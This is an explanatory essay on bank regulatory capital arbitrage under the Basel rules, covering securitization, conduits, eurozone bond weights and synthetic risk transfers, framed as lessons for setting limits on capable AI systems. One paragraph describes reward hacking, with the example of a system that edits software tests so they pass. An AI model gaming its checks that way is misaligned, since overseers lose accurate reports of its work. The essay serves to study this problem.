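# What Bank Capital Arbitrage Teaches About Setting Risk Limits for Capable AI Systems

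## Bank capital, risk weights and what it means to optimize against them

Bank capital requirements oblige a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. Since 1988, an international agreement has tied the required amount to a regulatory measure of how risky the bank's assets are. Banks soon learned to lower this measure while keeping most of the risk, which economists call regulatory capital arbitrage. Regulators have been amending the rules in response ever since. This long public record of skilled people searching for gaps in a numerical safety limit is relevant to the newer problem of setting limits for AI systems that search hard for ways to score well.

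### What capital does

Here is a small bank.

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 | Deposits and other debt | $94 |
| Home mortgages | $40 | Capital | $6 |
| Business loans | $40 | | |
| **Total** | **$100** | **Total** | **$100** |

Capital is the $6 that the bank doesn't owe to anyone. It is a source of funding, and the bank has lent it out along with the depositors' money, so a bank that "holds" capital doesn't keep it in a vault. Shareholders bear losses before depositors do. If $5 of loans go bad, the shareholders are left with $1 and the depositors can still get everything back. If $8 go bad, the shareholders have nothing and the bank is $2 short of what it owes.

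Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson (2008), in *The Sub-prime Crisis*, call capital a "thin sliver" between two very large numbers that can disappear quickly. A bank that has lost capital can sell new shares, keep its profits instead of paying dividends, or lend less. If many banks lend less at once, they can cause a recession, which is why a bank's losses matter even to people who have never dealt with it.

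Santos (2000), in *Bank Capital Regulation in Contemporary Banking Theory*, found no consensus among economists on whether banks need regulating at all, though two justifications recur. The first is the risk of bank runs. Depositors may withdraw at any moment, but the bank cannot turn its loans into cash quickly without taking a loss, and it pays depositors in the order they arrive. A depositor who merely expects others to panic therefore has good reason to withdraw before they do, and a sound bank can fail. The second is that depositors cannot readily check what the bank does with their money. Deposit insurance makes runs less likely but worsens the second problem, because insured depositors have no reason to check. A capital requirement ensures that some of the shareholders' own money is there to absorb losses first.

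### Risk weights

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that first met in 1975. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s left the Committee worried that the big international banks were running down their capital just as their risks were growing. Its answer was the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), which set a minimum for capital as a share of risk-weighted assets:

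required capital = 8% × (risk weight₁ × asset₁ + risk weight₂ × asset₂ + …)

At least half of that capital had to be "core" capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The risk weight is a percentage that depends on the kind of asset. There were only five of them (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%), and the main ones worked out like this:

| $100 of | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
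| Government bonds of an OECD country (roughly, the rich countries) | 0% | nothing |
| Loans to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 |
| Loans to a private company | 100% | $8 |

National supervisors could choose a low weight instead of zero for government bonds. The small bank above has risk-weighted assets of $0 + $20 + $40 = $60, so it needs $4.80 of capital. It has $6, a ratio of 10%.

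The rules also covered promises that were not yet on the balance sheet. A bank first converted the promise into an equivalent amount of lending, then applied the usual risk weight. An unused $100 credit line to a company converted at 50% if it ran for more than a year, so it required $4 of capital. A line of a year or less converted at zero and required no capital.

The Basel Committee considered a simpler ratio, capital divided by total assets, but preferred risk weights for three reasons: they made comparisons between countries fairer, they could include off-balance-sheet promises more easily, and they did not discourage banks from holding safe assets. The last reason has some force. Under the simpler ratio, a government bond requires as much capital as a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant chain, but it pays less interest. The weights were crude too, though, and the Committee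 admitted this, writing of "broad-brush judgements". A $100 loan to the restaurant chain needed $8 of capital, the same as a $100 loan to the soundest company in the country.

Later agreements changed the capital formula and added other requirements alongside it. Basel I, the 1988 agreement, set the 8% minimum and the fixed weights. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own statistical models, called internal models, to measure the risk of price swings in the assets they trade. Basel II, published in 2004, extended internal models to ordinary lending, so that a bank's own estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) could help set the requirement. It also added two "pillars", review by supervisors and public disclosure. In 2009, after the financial crisis, regulators issued a stopgap package informally called "Basel 2.5". The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes it as raising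 the requirements for securitizations (pools of loans repackaged as securities) and for market risk. Basel III, in 2010, required more capital of better quality, set minimum holdings of cash-like assets, and introduced a leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, without risk weights. Its final part, in 2017, added an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce risk-weighted assets below the figure given by the regulator's standard weights.

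None of this binds a bank until its country adopts it, which can take a long time. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for the last part of Basel III and issued three new proposals in March 2026. On December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, still expected to finish the rules "shortly", according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

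### Why banks treat capital as a tax

Suppose the small bank earns 5% on its assets and pays 4% on its debt. With $6 of capital it makes $1.24 a year, a return of about 21% for shareholders. With $3 of capital and $97 of debt it makes slightly less, $1.12, but the return rises to about 37%. The bank is also more fragile, because a $4 loss would wipe out $3 of capital but not $6.

In theory, shareholders should notice the fragility and demand a higher return for it. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that in an idealized market, a firm's mix of debt and shares does not affect its total cost of funding, because more capital makes each share safer and shareholders then accept a lower return. For real banks, though, interest is usually tax-deductible and dividends are not, and deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue let a fragile bank keep borrowing cheaply.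 Capital can therefore be expensive for a bank even where much of the expense is a lost subsidy rather than a cost to society.

Suppose shareholders want a 12% return and debt costs 4%, so each dollar of capital costs the bank an extra 8 cents a year. A $100 business loan needs $8 of capital, which adds 64 cents. A very safe company might pay only 50 cents more than the bank's own borrowing cost, so the loan loses money. If the bank judges that $2 of capital would be plenty for such a borrower, the extra cost at that level would be 16 cents and the loan would be profitable, so the bank sees the other $6 as a tax on a safe loan.

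In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review that the Basel Committee commissioned after ten years of the Accord, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) traced the problem to this gap between the capital that banks think they need and the capital that the rule requires. The gap was widest for the best borrowers, so banks most want to move their safest loans out from under the rule and are content to leave those for which $8 of capital is about right or too little.

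### What counts as arbitrage

David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who had taken part in that review, defined regulatory capital arbitrage in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). A bank engages in it when it substantially reduces the regulatory measure of its risk with little or no matching reduction in its economic risk, meaning the losses it stands to bear. Jones was mostly concerned with securitization, but the credit lines above are a simpler example. A bank replaces a company's two-year line with a one-year line that both sides expect to renew. The capital requirement falls from $4 to nothing. The risk falls a little, since the bank could decline to renew after twelve months, though it will be reluctant to do that to a good client.

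By contrast, a bank might sell a $100 business loan outright, with no promise to take it back, and put the money into government bonds. Its capital requirement drops by $8, and the buyer now bears the loan's risk. The bank has actually reduced its own risk, which is what the weights exist to encourage.

Fraud is different because it relies on false records. The 1988 text expressly excludes loans to companies engaged in speculative building from the 50% mortgage weight, so a bank that records a developer's loan as a home mortgage halves its capital requirement by lying. An inspector can prove the lie by checking the loan file, but the same check can't catch the one-year credit line, because every entry in its file is true.

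A risk weight can also be wrong because of honest measurement error. The Committee gave mortgages a low weight because losses on them had been very low in most countries. If house prices later fall further than they ever have, $4 of capital will turn out to be too little, but a bank that was writing the same mortgages all along won't have exploited the weight.

Error and arbitrage can be hard to tell apart. In the years before 2007, rating agencies gave their top grade to large amounts of securities backed by risky American mortgages. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson note that the grades seemed sensible given past mortgage history, but also that the agencies earned fees from the issuers they were grading. By then, American rules gave these securities a low risk weight when they were top-rated. Suppose one bank buys them because it trusts the rating. A second notices that they pay more than other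 top-rated securities and suspects a reason, but buys them anyway because the extra yield requires no extra capital. At a third, nobody has an opinion about the rating, and the traders are following instructions to buy whatever pays best within each risk weight. All three banks end up with the same securities and the same losses. Jones's definition is based on effects, so it probably covers all three, which seems harsh on the first. The third bank is the most instructive, because a security with too generous a rating tends to pay more than its grade would suggest. Traders who look for the highest yield within a risk weight therefore tend to buy the securities whose risk the regulator has underestimated, even if nobody intends it.

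Banks can also exploit a crude risk weight without lowering their capital requirement. If they replace sound business borrowers with shaky ones, the requirement stays at $8 per $100 lent and they collect more interest. Jackson and colleagues treated this separately from arbitrage and found the evidence on it thin and inconclusive, mainly because outsiders can hardly measure how much risk a bank is taking.

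Under the 1988 Accord, the average reported capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues thought that the Accord had, at least at first, pushed weak banks to rebuild their capital, although pressure from investors could explain part of the rise. They also concluded that banks had since learned to exploit the broad risk-weight categories, and that the ratios of some of the largest banks were starting to lose their meaning. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson, writing in the middle of the crisis, went much further. They said that the requirements had in effect put no constraint on risk-taking, pointing out that banks soon held far more capital than the minimum. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because supervisors in Britain and the United States were setting individual banks minimums above 8%, so a bank at 11% did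 not necessarily have room to spare. On either account, a rising ratio could no longer show by itself that a bank had become safer.

Banks still optimize against capital rules. The largest banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends on a score for their importance to the financial system. A bank can lower its score by shrinking the relevant business around the reporting date and building it up again afterwards. Supervisors call this window dressing, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) announced rule changes against it in October.

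### Proxies and optimizers

Risk-weighted assets are a proxy for the losses a bank might suffer. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but cannot be measured directly. A bank facing a capital requirement is an optimizer, meaning a person, firm or program that searches its options for the one that scores best on a given objective. The bank's objective is roughly its return to shareholders, and the capital requirement uses the proxy to limit what the bank may do.

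In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the general form of Goodhart's law is that a proxy becomes less reliable when people start to act on it.

The credit lines show why. The Basel Committee explained its one-year threshold by saying that longer maturity served "broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities". This may well have been true of the credit lines that existed in 1988, when companies that wanted two years asked for two years and nobody had a regulatory reason to choose otherwise. Once the rule required banks to hold capital against lines longer than a year, they had a reason to offer lines just short of a year, and the length of a line became a weaker indicator of its risk.

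Machine learning has the same difficulty. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a formula or program that scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way they did not intend, as when a system meant to fix faulty software edits the tests so that they pass.

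Basel II was largely an attempt to fix this problem by making the proxy more accurate. But a more accurate measure still has errors, and the optimizer still has reason to look for them. Bank regulators have therefore also had to ask, repeatedly since 1988, what kind of limit still binds a party that is searching for ways around it.

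## Securitization: keeping the risk while shrinking the requirement

Securitization was the most important tool of capital arbitrage in the 1990s. A bank sells a pool of loans to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The loans leave the bank's balance sheet, so the bank no longer has to hold capital against them. Whether the risk also leaves depends on the terms of the deal, and David Jones's 2000 paper described three ways to arrange those terms so that most of the risk stays with the bank.

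### Three ways to keep the risk

One way is to cut the pool into slices, called tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. Suppose a bank securitizes $42 of loans. Investors buy $40 of securities, and the bank lends the entity the remaining $2 on the understanding that investors come first. The bank's $2 is the first-loss piece. If some of the loans go bad, the losses fall like this:

| Losses on the $42 pool | Bank's loss if it had kept the loans | Bank's loss with the first-loss piece | Investors' loss |
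|---|---|---|---|
| $0.42 | $0.42 | $0.42 | nothing |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | nothing |
| $5 | $5 | $2 | $3 |

The pool comes from an example by Jackson and colleagues, in which the bank expects to lose 1% of its loans, or $0.42 for this pool. Investors would lose money only if losses reached nearly five times that amount, so the bank has transferred the risk of very large losses to them and kept the rest.

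The bank in the example starts with $200 of loans, all with a 100% risk weight, and $24 of capital, including a $2 reserve for loan losses that the rules let it count. Its capital ratio is 24/200, or 12.0%. If it sells $40 of loans outright and repays depositors with the money, the ratio rises to 24/160, or 15.0%. The increase is justified because the buyer now bears the risk of those loans.

If the bank instead securitizes $42 and keeps the first-loss piece, the American version of the rules required a full dollar of capital for each dollar of that piece. In effect the bank calculated its ratio as though the $2 were already lost:

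(24 − 2) / (200 − 42) = 13.9%

The ratio has moved more than halfway to the figure for an outright sale, though the bank still holds almost all the risk. The requirement on these loans has dropped from $3.36 (8% of $42) to $2. This technique saves capital only if the first-loss piece is smaller than 8% of the pool. Rating agencies require a smaller piece when the loans are better. For consumer loans and good business loans, less than 4% could be enough to earn the investors' securities an investment-grade rating. This gave banks another reason to securitize their best loans first.

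The bank could also change who makes the loans. The dollar-for-dollar rule applied to loans the bank had once owned. If the entity made the loans itself and the bank lent it the same $2 on the same terms, the $2 counted as ordinary credit to an outsider and required only 8% in capital, or 16 cents. The bank's ratio was then 24/160, or 15.0%, the same as if it had sold the loans outright, but its losses would still follow the table above. Jones called this remote origination, and it was common in the commercial-paper conduits that banks set up off their balance sheets.

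The last way is to support investors in a form that the rules do not count as a guarantee. Credit card securitizations relied heavily on one such form, the "early amortization" clause. Cardholders repay their balances quickly, and the entity normally uses the money to buy new balances. Under the clause, if losses pass a certain level, the repayments go to investors instead until they have all their money back. The bank must then fund its customers' new purchases itself, when those customers are having trouble paying. With this protection, investors often accepted a smaller guarantee, and in some cases, according to Jackson and colleagues, the capital requirement on the securitized loans fell to zero.

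By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had more than $200 billion of securitizations outstanding, not counting mortgages. That amount averaged more than 25% of their risk-weighted loans, and was close to 50% at several of them. In Europe, new securitizations by banks and other firms grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997.

It's hard to know how much of this was arbitrage. Banks also securitize loans to reach new investors or borrow more cheaply, and Jackson and colleagues thought that in many cases those were the only reasons. But the American figure left out privately placed deals and anything done with credit derivatives. While banks were preparing for Basel II, the trade magazine Euromoney described a wave of huge loan securitizations at the end of each year, done purely for the capital benefit, in which banks kept most of the economic risk.

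### The safety valve

Jones thought some of this arbitrage was useful. When a risk weight makes safe loans unprofitable, arbitrage lets a bank keep borrowers it would otherwise lose to competitors that don't face the rule. Jones therefore called it a safety valve and warned that regulators could do harm if they stopped it without correcting the weights.

The first-loss example supports this view more than one might expect. The bank can lose at most $2 on the pool and holds $2 of capital against it, so the pool is fully covered. The problem is the remaining $158 of loans. The uniform 8% is perhaps about right for a mixture of good and bad business loans, but if the bank moves the best ones into the pool and holds only 4.8% against them, it will have too little capital for the rest.

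Remote origination is harder to defend. The bank can still lose $2, but it needs only 16 cents of capital, less than half of what it *expects* to lose on the pool. That is too little to count as a correction on any plausible view of the original weight. One could still say that the weight on good loans was too high and that banks overshot when they got around it. A cleaner test is whether banks look for weights that are too low, which they would have no reason to do if arbitrage were only a safety valve for weights that are too high.

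### Choosing within a category

Jackson and colleagues had little evidence on whether banks chose riskier assets within each risk weight, but later researchers had data on individual purchases. They could also study new rules, in which regulators had used credit ratings to try to make the categories finer. From 2001, American rules gave securitized assets a weight of 20% if they were rated AAA to AA−, 50% for the A grades, 100% for the BBB grades and 200% for the BB grades, according to *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives* (Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos, 2018). On one of Basel II's scales, a AAA security had a basic weight of 12%, so €100 of it required €0.96 of capital.

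Securities with the same rating could differ a lot in yield. *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework* (Efing, 2016) compared the risk weights of 3,278 rated securities with their yield spreads (the extra interest they paid above a benchmark rate) and found a correlation of only 0.50. In every rating group, many securities had higher spreads than the typical security one group down.

A small model that Efing takes from earlier work shows why a bank short of capital would care about this more than others. The bank wants a high expected return and dislikes volatility, and the sum of its holdings, each multiplied by its risk weight, may not exceed a limit. The best portfolio under the limit is the one the bank would choose if there were no limit but each asset's expected return were

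expected return − λ × risk weight

Here λ measures how tightly the limit binds, and it is zero for a bank with capital to spare. Take two equally volatile securities with uncorrelated returns. Both have a 12% risk weight, and their expected returns are 0.3% and 0.9% above the bank's funding cost. A bank with plenty of capital holds three times as much of the second. If λ is one percentage point, the bank deducts 0.12 percentage points from each, leaving 0.18% and 0.78%, and holds more than four times as much of the second. The deduction would leave the mix of assets unchanged only if risk weights were proportional to expected returns, and the weights based on ratings were far from proportional.

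To test this, Efing used confidential Bundesbank records of the securities each German bank held in each quarter from 2007 to 2012. The main sample has 58 banks and 1,884 asset-backed securities (the kind that securitization produces). Efing checked whether each bank bought each security within six months of issue. Among securities with the same risk weight, one extra percentage point of yield spread made a purchase 34% more likely than average. The same increase made a purchase about 80% more likely for a bank at the 8% minimum capital ratio, and made no clear difference for banks with ratios above roughly 16%.

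Efing then used the statistical model to estimate what different banks would typically buy:

| Bank's capital ratio | Yield spread | Capital required per euro | Spread as a share of required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.12% | 2.4 cents | about 46% |
| 20% | 0.87% | 7.2 cents | about 12% |

The weaker bank takes more risk, as the market judges it, with a third of the capital. These estimates adjust for differences between securities. Without the adjustments, banks with ratios of 10% or less bought securities that required *more* capital than other banks' purchases, 3.33 cents per euro against 1.79. They also earned a much higher spread, 1.53% against 0.68%, so they still got more from each euro of required capital, about 74% against 47%. The fourfold gap in the table therefore depends on the adjustments.

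Efing tried to rule out the possibility that weak banks simply like risk, whatever the rules, by replacing the regulatory capital ratio with plain equity over total assets. The two ratios were almost unrelated in this sample. If a general taste for taking risks with creditors' money explained the purchases, equity over total assets should have predicted them at least as well as the regulatory ratio, but it didn't. Efing concedes that the study doesn't prove cause and effect, though the effect got stronger when comparing the same bank's choices at different times.

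Nine months after purchase, the securities that constrained banks had chosen also had more overdue loans behind them than others with the same risk weight. *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (Efing, 2020), the published version of the study, adds that they suffered more downgrades and larger losses in value. It is hard to believe that the banks had merely trusted the ratings, because a bank has no particular reason to trust ratings more when it is short of capital.

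Iannotta and colleagues argue that a loan's rating depends mostly on how much the lender should expect to lose, and very little on when the loss would come. Suppose a drug company will fail if it loses its only patent, a builder will fail if there is a recession, and the two events are equally likely. Loans to the two companies could get the same rating, but investors want a higher return on the builder's loan because it loses money when most other investments do. A bank that picks the best-paying loan in each rating group will therefore tend to choose loans like the builder's. Other banks following the same policy will too, so a recession would put them all in trouble at once.

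To measure this, Iannotta and colleagues calculated a "debt beta" for companies that had issued bonds, which is how strongly the value of a company's debt moves with the market. In a sample of 3,924 bonds, a company with a debt beta one standard deviation higher paid 14.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than others with the same rating. A rating one notch lower cost a company 15.7 basis points on average, so the ratings were missing nearly a full notch of risk that investors could see. The researchers found much the same for 3,115 large business loans.

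They also found that, among 165 American banks, those with less capital tended to pick loans with higher debt betas and higher interest within each rating. This result is less closely tied to capital rules than Efing's, because American rules from 1995 to 2010, the years they studied, generally gave business loans the same 100% risk weight whatever their rating. Iannotta and colleagues answer, correctly, that examiners had informally used ratings for decades to judge banks' assets, but this makes the banks' motive harder to identify.

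### Bonds with a weight of zero

Government bonds in the eurozone are the extreme case. European law gave a member state's bonds a zero risk weight if they were both denominated and funded in that state's currency. Since Greece and Germany share the euro, a bank in Frankfurt needed no capital for either country's bonds. In the model above, zero-weight assets carry no deduction, so a bank short of capital will favor those assets with the highest yields.

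Acharya and Steffen (2014), in *The "Greatest" Carry Trade Ever?*, studied the listed banks that took part in European stress tests, which showed what the banks held on five dates. A carry trade means borrowing cheaply to buy something that pays more, in this case borrowing short-term to buy the bonds of Greece, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Between March and December 2010, as these countries' bond yields rose further above Germany's, eurozone banks from outside the five countries bought more Spanish and Italian bonds. Their Spanish holdings grew from €13.4 billion to €25.8 billion and their Italian holdings from €75.6 billion to €97.7 billion.

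Holdings on five dates can't show much about the months in between, so Acharya and Steffen also looked at how bank shares moved from day to day between 2007 and 2013. With other influences held constant, a 1% fall in the five countries' bonds went with a fall of about 0.36% in European bank shares, and a 1% rise in German bonds went with a fall of about 2.3%. They take the second result as a sign that banks were borrowing short-term, since frightened investors pull money out of banks and put it into German bonds.

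That second figure is weak evidence for a carry trade, because American bank shares showed nearly the same pattern. But American banks showed no significant link to the five countries' bonds, and Acharya and Steffen think this is partly because they had to hold capital against those bonds. That seems doubtful, because American banks were still under rules based on the 1988 Accord, which gave a zero risk weight to the government bonds of OECD countries, including all five. European banks had other reasons to buy the bonds, such as being able to use them as collateral at the European Central Bank.

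Rival explanations for what European banks did are that banks may prefer their own country's bonds and that a government in trouble may press its banks to buy them. In the first half of 2012, after the European Central Bank lent about €1 trillion in three-year loans, banks from the five countries increased their holdings by 29% while foreign banks cut theirs by about 9%. Those explanations fit that episode at least as well as arbitrage does, but they don't fit the British and Scandinavian banks that also had significant exposure. Acharya and Steffen see arbitrage most clearly in banks from outside the five countries, where those with more risk-weighted assets relative to total assets had greater exposure. Weak capital was mainly associated with exposure inside the five countries, which they interpret as banks betting on their own survival. Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, reports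 that later studies confirmed that weaker banks were especially likely to use central bank money to buy government bonds.

The zero weight can't explain all of these purchases, but it meant that the capital rules did nothing to discourage them. Jones's defence doesn't apply here, since a weight of zero cannot be too high. Together with the German evidence, this suggests that the safety valve is at most a partial explanation, because banks sought out weights that were too low as well as getting around weights that were too high.

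### Tighter rules and synthetic risk transfers

Regulators closed the specific gaps that Jones had described. In 2001 American regulators began treating a first-loss piece the same way whether or not the bank had ever owned the loans, which removed the advantage of remote origination. Basel II added a capital requirement for credit card pools with early amortization clauses. Basel 2.5 raised the risk weights on securities backed by other securitizations.

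Regulators took longer to address the use of ratings. Efing notes that in 2014 the Basel Committee criticized its own rules for "mechanic reliance on external ratings" and for being too insensitive to risk. Its revised framework, which took effect in 2018, bases requirements more on the loans in the pool and on how much loss the lower slices can absorb. It also sets a minimum weight of 15% for most securitizations, so even the safest slice requires €1.20 of capital per €100. The United States went further and removed ratings from its capital rules. Under its replacement formula, the slices of a typical pool together require about one and a half times as much capital as the loans, so a bank that securitizes its loans and keeps every slice raises its own requirement.

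These changes made the old deals less attractive, but a bank can still choose among the assets within each category. The zero weight for government bonds also remains. The Basel Committee reviewed it and decided in 2017 not to change it. Acharya and Steffen point out that governments have an interest in keeping it because it helps them borrow.

In the newest version of the practice, called synthetic risk transfer, the bank keeps its loans and pays investors to take the first losses, which banks kept in the 1990s deals. Jackson and colleagues noticed in 1999 that credit derivatives were making "synthetic" securitizations cheaper to arrange than the ordinary kind. A deal under the American formula might start with a bank that has $100 of business loans, which require $8 of capital. Investors pay the bank $12.50 for notes, and it repays them less if the loans go bad. The bank now bears only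 losses beyond $12.50, so the other $87.50 gets a weight of 20% and requires $1.40. The bank pays the investors a high rate of interest, and its capital requirement falls by $6.60.

This may not be arbitrage by Jones's definition, because the bank has actually got rid of the losses that are most likely to happen. It is closer to buying insurance, and like insurance it can expire while the bank still needs it. A bank that replaces its loans as they mature will then have to find new investors, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

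The debate in 2025 and 2026 has partly been about whether securitization rules are now too strict. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed lower capital requirements for some of the safer slices, hoping to revive a market that had shrunk since the crisis. The source of investors' money is more worrying. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2024 that banks were lending to some of the funds that bought these notes.

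Suppose a fund buys the $12.50 of notes with $2.50 of its own money and $10 borrowed from a second bank. At the ordinary 8%, the second bank needs $0.80 of capital for its loan. The two banks together now need $2.20, down from the $8 the first bank used to need alone. But only $2.50 of the $12.50 that absorbs the first losses comes from outside the banking system. If $6 of the loans go bad, the fund loses all $2.50 of its own money and the second bank loses $3.50. Both banks' figures are correct, and this can happen without either bank breaking a rule or knowing what the other was doing.

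## Off-balance-sheet vehicles: moving risk outside the measured boundary

In the 1990s, securitizing banks usually kept a small slice of each pool, and the rules required some capital against it. Conduits let banks hold even less capital against the risk they kept. By 2007, conduits held more than $1 trillion of assets that barely affected the banks' capital ratios, although banks had promised to cover nearly all the losses.

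### How a conduit works

A conduit is an off-balance-sheet entity that a bank sets up to buy long-term assets with short-term money. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. Most bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, IOUs that usually mature within 30 days. As each batch came due, the conduit sold new paper to repay it. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest savers' cash and may hold only highly rated paper.

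*Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes a conduit called Ormond Quay, which the German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank set up in 2004. In July 2007 it held $11.4 billion of securities, all rated AAA, almost 80% of them backed by residential or commercial mortgages. It had about $12 billion of commercial paper outstanding and only $36 million of equity, so a 1% loss on its securities would have wiped out the equity. Investors bought the commercial paper because Sachsen had promised to repay them if Ormond Quay couldn't.

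Suppose a conduit has $100 of paper outstanding and its assets fall in value to $90. Investors get nervous and stop buying new paper. The conduit can't repay the old paper, because its assets won't pay out for years. The bank therefore pays investors their full $100 and takes over assets worth $90. It loses $10, just as it would have if it had owned the assets all along.

Whether this promise required capital depended on its wording. Regulators in the United States and most of Europe recognized two main kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and it had to hold as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity guarantee lapsed if the assets were already in default. In theory it covered only a temporary shortage of cash, so it required no capital if it ran for a year or less.

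Banks defined "default" so that the exception almost never applied. For rated securities, it usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, which is ten notches below AAA. For unrated assets, it meant that the share of overdue loans had passed some threshold, and that share changes slowly. Half of all outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so an investor who saw trouble coming could refuse to renew and collect from the bank well before the assets met the definition.

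For $100 of business loans, the American requirements were:

| Arrangement | Who bears the losses | Capital before the 2004 rule | Capital after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans on the balance sheet | Bank | $8 | $8 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | Bank | $8 | $8 |
| Conduit with a short-term liquidity guarantee | Bank, in nearly all cases | nothing | $0.80 |

In practice the last figure was a little higher, because most of these conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5–10% of their assets. If the guarantee covered 10%, the bank needed $0.80 of capital for that $10 and $0.72 for the other $90.

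In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% of all conduit paper and credit guarantees covered 13%. Another 19% was "extendible", meaning the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before investors were repaid. The remaining 7% came from structured investment vehicles (SIVs), conduits that also sold longer-term debt without any guarantee. Investors in extendible paper and SIVs did bear some of the risk.

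### The 2004 exemption

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, having hidden debts in entities built much like conduits. The body that sets American accounting standards responded in January 2003 with a rule that made a company consolidate an entity, or include its assets and debts in the company's own accounts, if the company bore most of the entity's risks or received most of its rewards. Banks feared that they would soon have to hold full capital against their conduits, and the amount of conduit paper did not grow between late 2001 and late 2004.

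In *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (July 2004), the four American banking regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) let banks permanently leave consolidated conduits out of their risk-weighted assets, reasoning that banks faced "limited risk exposure" to them. Yet the regulators recognized that even a short-term liquidity guarantee exposes a bank to credit risk, since a conduit might call on it "at the first sign of deterioration" in the assets. They had proposed counting 20% of each short-term guarantee as if it were a loan. Seven commenters called this too high, pointing to low past losses, and the regulators cut it to 10%. They had also proposed denying the low rate to guarantees that could fund loans 60 days overdue, but relaxed this to 90 days.

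They justified 10% partly by saying it was closer to the capital banks themselves set aside for these guarantees. That is a poor benchmark, because banks based their estimates on years when investors had never refused to renew on a large scale.

Regulators refused a request to leave consolidated conduits out of the leverage ratio as well. But banks could avoid consolidation by selling a small security called an expected-loss note. Under the accounting rule, consolidation depended on who bore most of a conduit's *expected* losses, which were tiny for AAA assets. If a conduit had $1,000 of assets and expected losses of $1, an outsider could buy a note that absorbed the first $1 of losses, and the bank no longer had to consolidate. The bank still bore any loss beyond that dollar. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that such notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured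 two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet.

Conduit paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. The timing alone is weak evidence that the 2004 capital rule contributed, because all kinds of credit were booming. But commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion to $900 billion between September 2004 and July 2007, while mortgage lenders and other sponsors, which faced looser capital rules, did not increase their use of such guarantees. The rule raised the capital requirement from zero to a tenth of the normal amount, so if it contributed to the growth, it most likely did so by removing the threat of a full requirement.

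### Which banks used conduits

If banks used conduits to save capital, those with the least capital should have used them most. Acharya and colleagues tested this on 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets, using data for 2000 to 2006. The average bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper equaled 25% of its equity. Banks whose ratio of equity to total assets was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) higher had less of this exposure, by about 10 percentage points of equity. The regulatory capital ratio had no clear relationship with conduit use.

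Acharya and colleagues found that plain equity predicted banks' use of conduits and the regulatory ratio did not. Efing found the reverse for German banks' purchases of securities. Both interpret their results as a sign of arbitrage. Acharya and colleagues reasonably explain that conduits improve the regulatory ratio, so a bank that uses them heavily no longer looks short of capital. But by Efing's reasoning, a link with plain equity could just mean that thinly capitalized banks like risk.

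They therefore looked at conduits with credit guarantees, which carry the same risk but save no capital, and found no significant link with either ratio. This supports the arbitrage explanation only modestly, because banks had so little of this exposure (1.8% of equity on average) that the test could not have detected an effect of the same relative size.

Acharya and colleagues also estimated how much conduits were worth to a bank. If shareholders require a return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, avoiding an 8% capital requirement saves 0.4% of assets a year. The two banks for which they could find figures were earning only about 0.1% of assets on their conduits, so a full requirement would have turned that profit into a loss of about 0.3%. This calculation assumes a risk weight of 100%. Top-rated securities had a 20% weight, so full capital would have cost only 0.08% and left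 a profit of about 0.02%. The estimate is more convincing for conduits that held ordinary loans.

### Spain, Portugal and Canada

In the early 2000s, Spain's bank regulator began to require the full 8% capital against conduit assets, whatever the guarantee, reportedly because it was worried about a housing boom. Portugal had a similar rule. Acharya and Schnabl found no Portuguese banks that sponsored conduits and only one Spanish bank that did, Santander. It had conduits through its British subsidiary, Abbey National, and it is unclear whether the Spanish requirement applied to them.

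The contrast fits the arbitrage explanation well, but it involves only two countries, and a regulator that is strict about conduits is probably strict about other things. Spanish banks also had plenty of opportunities to lend at home. Many of them later got into serious trouble over domestic property loans, so keeping them out of conduits did not make them safe.

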